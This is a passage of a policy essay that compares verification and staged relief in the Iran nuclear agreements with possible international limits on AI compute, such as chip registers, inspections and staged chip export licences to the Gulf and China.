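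Nephew proposed a narrower deal on the strait and on what remains of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's restricted oil income would go into an account run by a third party, perhaps Pakistan, which would release money each month as long as ships could pass freely. Traffic through the strait is easy to observe, so both sides could check the condition for themselves.

### Where the talks stood in early December 2026

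American and Iranian envoys exchanged messages through mediators in New York in September, their first such contact since July, but neither side announced a change of position, according to Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026). Vance later proposed direct talks in a letter to Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the letter positive but saw no need to meet. The Arms Control Association reported that on 12 November Trump told Vance to concentrate on domestic issues instead.

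Araghchi said on 29 November that a two-day proposal was still open. According to the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala, Iran's demands include an end to the blockade, sanctions relief, the release of its frozen assets and a formal declaration that the war is over. Iran says it could then restore security in the strait within 48 hours and begin talks on a wider agreement. Hindustan Times reported that Washington wants a roadmap and written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the uranium enriched to 60% but not to send it abroad. Iran is in effect asking again for the order in paragraph 13, with relief in place before nuclear talks begin.

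| Deal | Who moves first | Who verifies | What releases relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Plan of Action, 2013 | Iran by a few hours on the first day, then both in instalments | The IAEA, monthly | Iran's opening freeze for the trade relief; fixed dates for five of the eight first payments and IAEA confirmation for three |
| JCPOA, 2015 | Iran, in one large block | The IAEA for Iran's steps; nobody for the relief | An IAEA report that Iran has finished the listed steps |
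| EU draft, 2022 (never agreed) | Both, in four phases, with Iran dismantling centrifuges last | The IAEA for Iran's steps; Iran also wanted to check the relief itself | Signature for the first funds, then completion of each phase, with the main relief on day 120 |
| Memorandum, June 2026 | The United States on oil waivers; both on the strait and the blockade; nuclear steps wait for a final deal | Nobody named; the parties would set up a monitoring mechanism later | Signature, under a US licence that Washington could cancel |

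## Which steps in an AI compute agreement could be verified first

The JPOA and the JCPOA could tie relief to inspections because Iran's steps involved things inspectors could count, weigh or look at. Most proposals for international limits on AI would apply similar checks to compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Training a model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations and produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. An agreement could limit the operations in one training run, the chips a country holds outside monitored sites, or the ways it uses its data centres.

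*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such an agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. The parties, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training. The ceilings range a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

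Governments had not agreed to any such limit by early December 2026. After their September summit, the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents, and experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little beyond that. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent also described an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put it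 in a written statement. None of these arrangements limits chips or training, so the methods below exist only as proposals.

### A counterpart for each of Iran's steps

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a computer scientist's review of 20 methods, grades each by how ready it is. A "deployable" method already works in some form, and a "near-term" one needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. The table uses these grades, except for sealed storage, which Ansari does not grade.

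| Iran's step | Counterpart for compute | What an inspector would observe | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare centrifuges, rotor tubes and enrichment plans | Declare data centres, chips and large training runs | Documents to compare with sales records and visits | Deployable |
| Admit inspectors | Open data centres to inspection, some of it at short notice | Buildings, chips and power supply | Deployable |
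| Count centrifuges | Register each chip by a unique number | Chips in their racks, checked against the register | Near-term for the register |
| Let the IAEA monitor ore and rotor production | Track new chips from the factory | Factory output and deliveries | Deployable in part, near-term as a full system |
| Store surplus centrifuges under seal | Seal surplus chips or switch them off | Seals, camera footage and power use | Not graded |
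| Cap enrichment at 3.67% | Limit the data that groups of chips can exchange | Cables and network equipment | Near-term for whole sites, speculative inside chips |
| Cap the uranium stockpile | Cap the operations in a training run | Usage records signed by the chips | Requires R&D |
| Fill the Arak calandria with concrete | Build off-switches into chips | Whether chips stop when a licence expires | Requires R&D |

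Inspectors could start by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that if governments let inspectors into data centres, they could immediately start counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none left. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of where chips are. But Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats inspections as a long-term goal, because the IAEA agreed its model inspection agreement only thirteen years after its founding. Both views can be right, since counting chips needs no new technology but governments may take years to allow it.

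Declarations are also easy to start. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. However, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on companies' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

Chip production is the closest match to the Iranian case. ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC makes nearly all of the chips, and three companies make the high-speed memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today. In Iran, monitoring the centrifuge workshops turned out to matter more than sealing the stored centrifuges. Chip production would be easier to monitor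 than those workshops were, because so few plants can make the chips.

People can also provide evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely separate ways of checking large-scale computing. Three of them (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence) need little preparation. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever ordered it. The other three use security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these three until researchers have made much more progress.

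### Limits on links and records of use

A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. Answering users' questions with a finished model needs much less traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could still answer questions but could not train together efficiently. Inspectors would check the wiring without seeing anyone's code, much as inspectors at Natanz checked that welded pipes stopped Iran from drawing off enriched uranium.

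Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing equipment. Ansari is less optimistic, partly because new training methods need far less communication. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. These models were small by the standards of leading developers, but the trend means limits on links could become less useful during an agreement.

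Inspectors would need to account for a site's chip time to check how much training it has done. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the site can do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the month. The operator declares what each chip did, and inspectors rerun a random sample of the work and compare the results. If 1% of the declared work were false, there would be only about a 5% chance that 300 random checks would all pass.

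A strict ceiling requires much more accurate accounting than a loose one. If inspectors can explain 97% of the chip-hours, the other 3% is enough for about 8 × 10²³ operations, which is close to a ceiling of 10²⁴ but less than a thousandth of a ceiling of 10²⁷. The reruns would also have to run on computers that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

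Chips could instead record their own work and sign the record with a secret key stored inside them. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and a hostile owner might alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. An agreement signed in 2027 could therefore not rely on signed records until the early 2030s.

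Off-switches would take similar work, and governments might reject them even if they worked. Under the most detailed design, a chip would stop unless someone kept renewing its licence, so whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Filling the Arak calandria with concrete gave the powers no such control over the rest of Iran's programme. Destroying chips would be a closer parallel to Arak. Scher and colleagues say a country might need a decade or more to recover if the parties scrapped existing chips and the industry that makes them. Their proposal would keep the chips under monitoring so that people could go on using current AI systems, and they accept that this would let a country that broke the agreement move faster.

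### Where the comparison fails

A centrifuge stored in Hall B for five years could still enrich uranium at its old rate. A chip sealed for five years would also work as before, but it would have lost most of its commercial value because it would compete with much faster chips. A country that stored its chips would therefore lose more than Iran did by storing centrifuges, and the chips' owner could not recover that loss by breaking the seals.

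Inspectors could confirm 3.67% enrichment from a uranium sample that revealed little else. Checking AI chips could reveal more because, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, one group of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence work and the armed forces. To check a training run, inspectors might have to examine the network traffic and the work itself, which could show them how a leading company trains its models or how quickly a state could expand its computing. Daley adds that better monitoring tools could make governments less willing to be monitored, because the tools would extract more secrets from the same data.

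Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year, according to Scher and colleagues. After three years at that rate, developers could match the results of a 10²⁴ run with about 4 × 10²² operations. The enrichment work needed for a bomb does not fall this way, so the JCPOA could keep its 3.67% limit unchanged for fifteen years. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the ceiling as algorithms improved. To avoid eventually having to monitor consumer computers, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, a limit that inspectors could not verify by counting.

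Iran could also ship its enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could confirm that it had gone. A country cannot prove in the same way that it has given up a model, because it could keep a copy of the weights. Monitors could verify limits on future training, but an agreement could not undo past training. Daley argues that detecting a banned run only after someone has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning". By contrast, if Iran had reconnected its centrifuges at Natanz, the powers would still have had months to respond.

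Finally, no agency has the authority or records for AI compute that the IAEA had for nuclear material in Iran. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), one of the eight proposals, takes the IAEA as its model because the agency combines visits, cameras, satellite images, environmental samples and accounts of nuclear material. Most of these have a counterpart for compute, but environmental samples do not. Inspectors found uranium particles at the Turquzabad warehouse after the containers stored there were gone, but a training run leaves no residue in a building. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's form without the physical evidence behind its findings. That is too pessimistic about the chips themselves, which inspectors can count, but fair about how people have used them.

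### Should an agreement wait for a complete inventory?

Before inspectors can notice missing chips, they need to know how many there are and where. The best public figures come from the research group Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it identified the data centres for only roughly 3 million, about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this data, guess that further research would leave about a million chips unexplained. Governments could do better by combining sales records with intelligence, and most owners presumably have nothing to hide.

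Satellite images can reveal large data centres. In one test, a program that sorted satellite images found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, but missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that this was a single study and that deliberate concealment could hide larger sites too. Whether a gap of this size matters depends on the agreement's ceiling on operations. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100s would do 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷. Satellite images could therefore play a much larger part in verification if the ceiling were 10²⁷.

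Scher and colleagues want governments to find the existing chips rather than rely on voluntary declarations, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. They reject the argument that new chips will soon make the old ones unimportant, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If their estimate of algorithmic progress is right, after three years a hidden stock could do work that would have taken 27 times as many chips at the start, unless an agreement also slowed research.

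Waiting for a complete inventory would also let factories keep making chips that nobody was tracking. Inspectors can follow a new chip much more easily than they can find an old one. Once they tracked all new production, the stock of unregistered chips they had to search for would stop growing. It would probably be better to start with declarations, counts and production tracking, and keep looking for older chips after the agreement takes effect.

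The powers did not wait for a full account of Iran's past weapons work before lifting sanctions either, but the IAEA's board formally closed the issue, which made it easier for Iran to treat later questions as settled. In a compute agreement, the parties could keep the chip inventory open, publish an estimate of the chips not yet accounted for, and give inspectors the right to follow up on new evidence at any site.

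Governments would still have to decide how many missing chips they could accept, which measurements alone cannot settle. Daley compares the problem with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley suggests that governments, companies and independent scientists test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades on similar work before the 1996 test-ban treaty, and he argues that AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially.

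## Releasing benefits in stages under an AI compute agreement

Inspectors could already check several of the steps a compute agreement might contain, but withholding a benefit until they do so works only if the benefit is worth waiting for. For Iran, that benefit was sanctions relief. The nearest equivalent in AI is access to advanced chips, because the US government decides which foreign buyers may have the best ones. It has been releasing them to the Gulf states in portions, under conditions it has mostly kept private.

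### What a supplier could hold back

| Benefit | How the supplier could take it back | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for chips | Stop future shipments; chips already delivered stay where they are | US licences for data centres in the Gulf |
| Cloud access (renting chips in someone else's data centre) | Close the account | Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chip must screen their remote users |
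| Access to AI models | Close the account, unless the recipient holds the weights | Microsoft offers OpenAI and Anthropic models from its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
| Shared research compute | Refuse the next allocation | Microsoft grants computing time to partners of its Abu Dhabi research lab |
| Removal from control lists | Issue a new rule | The United States took the UAE off two restrictive lists in July 2026 |

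Some published proposals link benefits like these to safety duties. Daley wants the parties to a US–Chinese monitoring agreement to agree in advance on the consequences of a breach, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. He covers withdrawing benefits but does not set out a schedule for granting them. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme that would build the condition into the chip. A program approved by an international body would check a model's inputs and outputs, and the chips would compute only while they received a signature proving that the check was running. They think engineers could build this in one to four years.

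### Chip licences for the Gulf

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issues the licences, and Microsoft obtained them for its UAE data centres under two administrations. Under President Biden, it shipped chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s. In September 2025, the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 after updating the safeguards it required. Microsoft also signed a binding agreement with G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, in which both promised to meet US standards on security, export controls and customer screening.

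In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced an AI partnership and broke ground on the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). American officials had outlined shipments of hundreds of thousands of chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but the licences came more slowly. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expected the company's security work to open the way for other American cloud firms.

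The first large approvals for Gulf companies came on 19 November 2025, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish, and said that BIS would monitor compliance (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025), which relies on CNBC, reports that the UAE side had replaced Chinese-made systems, removed Chinese staff and sold related holdings. The Saudi side's safeguards remained undisclosed.

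So the UAE, like Iran, apparently moved first. It then waited almost six months for the chips. Its ambassador in Washington announced on 8 May 2026 that the first had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026).

The 35,000 chips looked like a first instalment. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reported that Humain expected to need 400,000 over four years, so the approval covered less than 9% of its plans. But neither government published what Humain would have to do to get the next batch. The Middle East Institute, which favours building more American AI capacity in the Gulf, argues that the Commerce Department should publish its security requirements and give Gulf buyers a clear roadmap.

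### The July 2026 rule and its expiry date

BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) replaced most of the licensing for the UAE with a list of approved buyers. The UAE's government agencies, G42 and its cloud arm Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) can now receive advanced AI chips there without a licence. Everyone else in the country still needs one. Another company can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. Saudi Arabia has no such status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

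BIS cited the UAE's technology controls and its help in the war against Iran as reasons for the change, but did not cite an inspection or a completed list of steps. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials lobbied the White House directly after the war began, and that the UAE's part in the fighting persuaded senior officials it was a reliable ally. It also reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42, had joined others in a deal to put $500 million into a Trump family cryptocurrency company. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Published criteria for the change would have made that denial easier to check.

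The approval for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027, and the rule is unclear about what would extend it. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that the two companies must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. Under the regulation itself, the approval lapses automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS", with no mention of nationality. On a literal reading of the regulation, G42 could become a U.S. company and still lose its access if BIS issued no notice.

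It is also unclear what becoming a US company means. Export-control experts quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a condition. It might require only incorporation in a US state, or the sale of a majority stake, or a separate board for the sensitive parts of the business. The article suggests that Washington may want a checkpoint in case technology leaks to China, a bargaining chip in wider economic talks, or an American share of the company. In 2015 Iran could work through Annex V paragraph by paragraph and know when it had finished, whereas G42 has a deadline but no agreed way to tell whether it has met the condition.

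### Licences for China

Six months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also eased controls on chip exports to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and weaker chips and began to judge each application separately. Exporters must certify that American customers will not face delays and that total shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

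An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. It confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated, which protects the US government against mislabelled goods. Chinese buyers must secure the chips and screen anyone who uses them remotely. But neither the quantity nor the timing of shipments depends on what Chinese developers train, so the arrangement limits the sale without securing any restraint on training in return.

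### What the Iran record suggests about the design

Under the JCPOA, most UN and EU sanctions relief followed almost automatically once the IAEA had reported. The UN Security Council also adopted a default rule for sales of sensitive nuclear goods to Iran. When a state proposed a sale, the Joint Commission had 20 working days to make a recommendation, or 30 with an extension. The recommendation then stood unless the Council rejected it within five working days.

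Chip exporters have faced the opposite default, because they cannot ship until BIS answers. The 30-day limit in the UAE rule is an improvement, but BIS set no consequence for missing it. A compute agreement could let a shipment go ahead a set number of days after inspectors certify a step, unless the supplier objects publicly and gives a reason. Suppliers would probably resist this for their most advanced chips. They would have more reason to accept it if the waiting period began only once inspectors had full access.

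BIS both decides on chip exports and judges the buyers' conduct, whereas the IAEA had no sanctions of its own to lift. The laboratory testing rule for chip sales to China is a useful partial model, because the tester cannot profit from the sale. An agreement that two governments are meant to trust would have to drop the requirement that the laboratory be American. National AI institutes could share the certification work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional treaty, cites the British and American institutes' joint testing of Anthropic and OpenAI models as evidence that public bodies can audit developers.

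A supplier can cancel cloud access in a day, but it cannot recall chips it has already delivered. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to keep some control over delivered chips. Chipmakers would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks compliance with agreed rules and, if the parties wish, enforces them. The processor could confirm roughly where the chip is or stop a training run that exceeds a limit. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), argues that enforcement adds little to verification, because anyone willing to break the rules openly would move to ordinary chips. The value of enforcement therefore depends on how many other chips the recipient can get.

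The recipient also needs to know that it received what the supplier promised. This should be easier than it was for Iran, whose relief depended on foreign banks, because a buyer can count chips and test their speed. The cause of a delay is harder to establish. In October 2026 Humain ordered about 27,000 more chips from Nvidia, with about 6,000 to be delivered from late 2026 and 21,000 from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the later batch still needs a final contract and that Saudi Arabia depends on US export approvals. If those chips come late, the cause could be Nvidia, the building work or BIS. As with OFAC's licences for Iran, the recipient could hold the supplier government only to the dates of the government's own decisions.

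### An invented example: 100,000 chips in four stages

Suppose a supplier promises a recipient 100,000 chips in return for four steps, and inspectors from a neutral body certify each step. The numbers are invented.

| Month | What inspectors certify | Chips released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The recipient has declared its data centres, and inspectors have visited them all | 25,000 | 25,000 |
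| 6 | Every chip at those sites matches a register | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 9 | Cameras and power meters work at every site | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 12 | Inspectors can account for three months of chip use | 25,000 | 100,000 |

The alternative is to release all 100,000 chips at once in month 12, modeled on Implementation Day. One way to compare the two schedules is to count chip-months (one chip available for one month) over the first two years.

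| What happens | Four stages | Single release |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is on time | 1.65 million chip-months | 1.2 million |
| The register certificate is two months late and delays the later steps | 1.5 million | 1.0 million |
| The supplier withdraws in month 10 | 1.35 million | 0 |

The late certificate reduces the recipient's benefit by about 9% with four stages and 17% with a single release. If the later steps could go ahead on time anyway, the recipient would lose nothing with a single release and only 50,000 chip-months with four stages. A delay at the end matters most because, with a single release, every chip waits for the last item. Both sides will be tempted to excuse that item, as the Joint Commission did with Iran's uranium waste.

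If inspectors found 2,000 registered chips missing in month 10, the supplier would already have sent 75,000 chips and would still hold 25,000. The agreement might let it withhold five chips for each missing one, or 10,000 in total, until the recipient accounted for the missing chips. The supplier would send the other 15,000 when inspectors certified the last step. Under a single release, it would still hold all 100,000 chips and so have more leverage, but stopping the whole deal over 2,000 chips would be drastic, and the likely alternative is to overlook them. If the chips disappeared in month 13, the supplier would have nothing left to withhold under either plan.

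Remote access could fill that gap. If 25,000 of the chips stayed in the supplier's own data centres and the recipient used them online, the supplier could suspend access at any time. This would let it respond to a breach, but it would also let a new government in the supplier country abandon the deal and cut off the recipient without cause.

If the supplier withdraws in month 10, staging lets the recipient keep the 75,000 chips it received for three certified steps. Under a single release, it would have done the same work and received no chips. That would be a worse position than Iran's in 2018, when Iran had already had two years of oil sales. Withdrawal would also hurt the supplier, because the recipient could send the inspectors home and use the 75,000 chips unobserved.

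Staging protects the supplier less than the chip counts imply. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the first 25,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 11 hours. If the agreement's ceiling were that low, the recipient would have enough chips for a banned run after month 3. With a ceiling of 10²⁷, the same chips would need about 15 months and 100,000 chips less than four, so holding chips back would delay a banned run by months. The invented schedule also delivers 50,000 chips before the cameras and meters needed to monitor them. A supplier would do better to require the monitoring first.

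Making each release smaller than the last, as Martin and Schlag advise, would leave the supplier with less to withhold near the end. With releases of 40,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 chips, it would hold only 10,000 in month 10 instead of 25,000. The recipient's duties would continue for years after the last delivery, so a continuing benefit, such as remote access or the right to buy the next generation of chips, probably matters more than the exact split.

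### When neither side is the supplier

The example works because one side has chips that the other wants. But the United States and China each have their own AI companies and data centres, and each mainly wants the other to hold back or at least give notice. Daley argues for an agreement based on notice. Both governments would declare in advance any training run above a set size and let a jointly run secretariat check the declarations, but neither would have to accept a cap.

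He argues that such a bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that thought its lead would be decisive would lose by giving warning, even with better inspection.

Restraint and information cannot be held in escrow until an inspector certifies compliance. If one side took a large block of steps first, as Iran did, it would reveal its data centres and get only a promise in return. Small, matching steps would work better. If each country had twelve large data centres and opened one to inspection each month, on the same day as the other, a government that stopped would be at most one site ahead. Opening the same number of sites would not mean equal disclosure, however, if one country's data centres were much larger or did more military work.

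Even if a country stops future visits, it also cannot take back what inspectors have already learned. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to verify what monitors collected, kept and passed on. That would let each government check the other's performance, which Iran could never do with its sanctions relief.

Rivals could still trade market access. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that countries might be satisfied with verifying publicly available models, since companies would hesitate to spend heavily on a model they could not release. Each government could then admit the other's models to its market only if their training records passed a check. This would work better on companies than on states, because an army or intelligence service can use a model that it never sells.

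The United States still has chips that Chinese companies want, so it could in theory offer more H200s in exchange for Chinese transparency. But Beijing would be opening its data centres in return for licences that BIS grants one application at a time and can stop granting. Iranian critics of the JCPOA made much the same complaint about American waivers.

### Should negotiators borrow from the Iran deal at all?

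In paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the Security Council decided that the JCPOA's provisions apply only between Iran and the E3/EU+3 and "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other State". Under paragraph 24, this disclaimer survives even if the old sanctions return. A state therefore could not cite the JCPOA as a legal basis for demanding the same terms. Negotiators of an AI compute agreement could still copy its drafting methods, such as a numbered list of steps and a report that triggers the release of benefits.

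The political objection is stronger. Iran was under sanctions from most of the world's large economies and had much to gain from ending them. The UAE is a military partner that has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42, and the UAE has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. EnterpriseAM thinks these ties give Washington a big incentive to keep supplying chips. If stopping shipments would also hurt the supplier, the recipient has less reason to believe that a missed step would stop them.

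Supporters of a gate can point to the same case. Because access is at Washington's discretion, G42 is unsure whether it will have access after April 2027, and outsiders can't tell what the Gulf companies did to earn theirs. A written list of conditions would help with both problems, but the American government would lose some freedom to reward allies for unrelated favours, which it may not want to give up.

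G42 can already buy advanced chips without a licence, so a later agreement on safety or monitoring would have to offer it something else or threaten to take that access back. The approval expires in April 2027, and BIS could then set new conditions for renewing it without breaking a promise. It could replace the condition about becoming a US company with a short list of security steps, and renew the approval when an outside auditor confirms that G42 has taken them.
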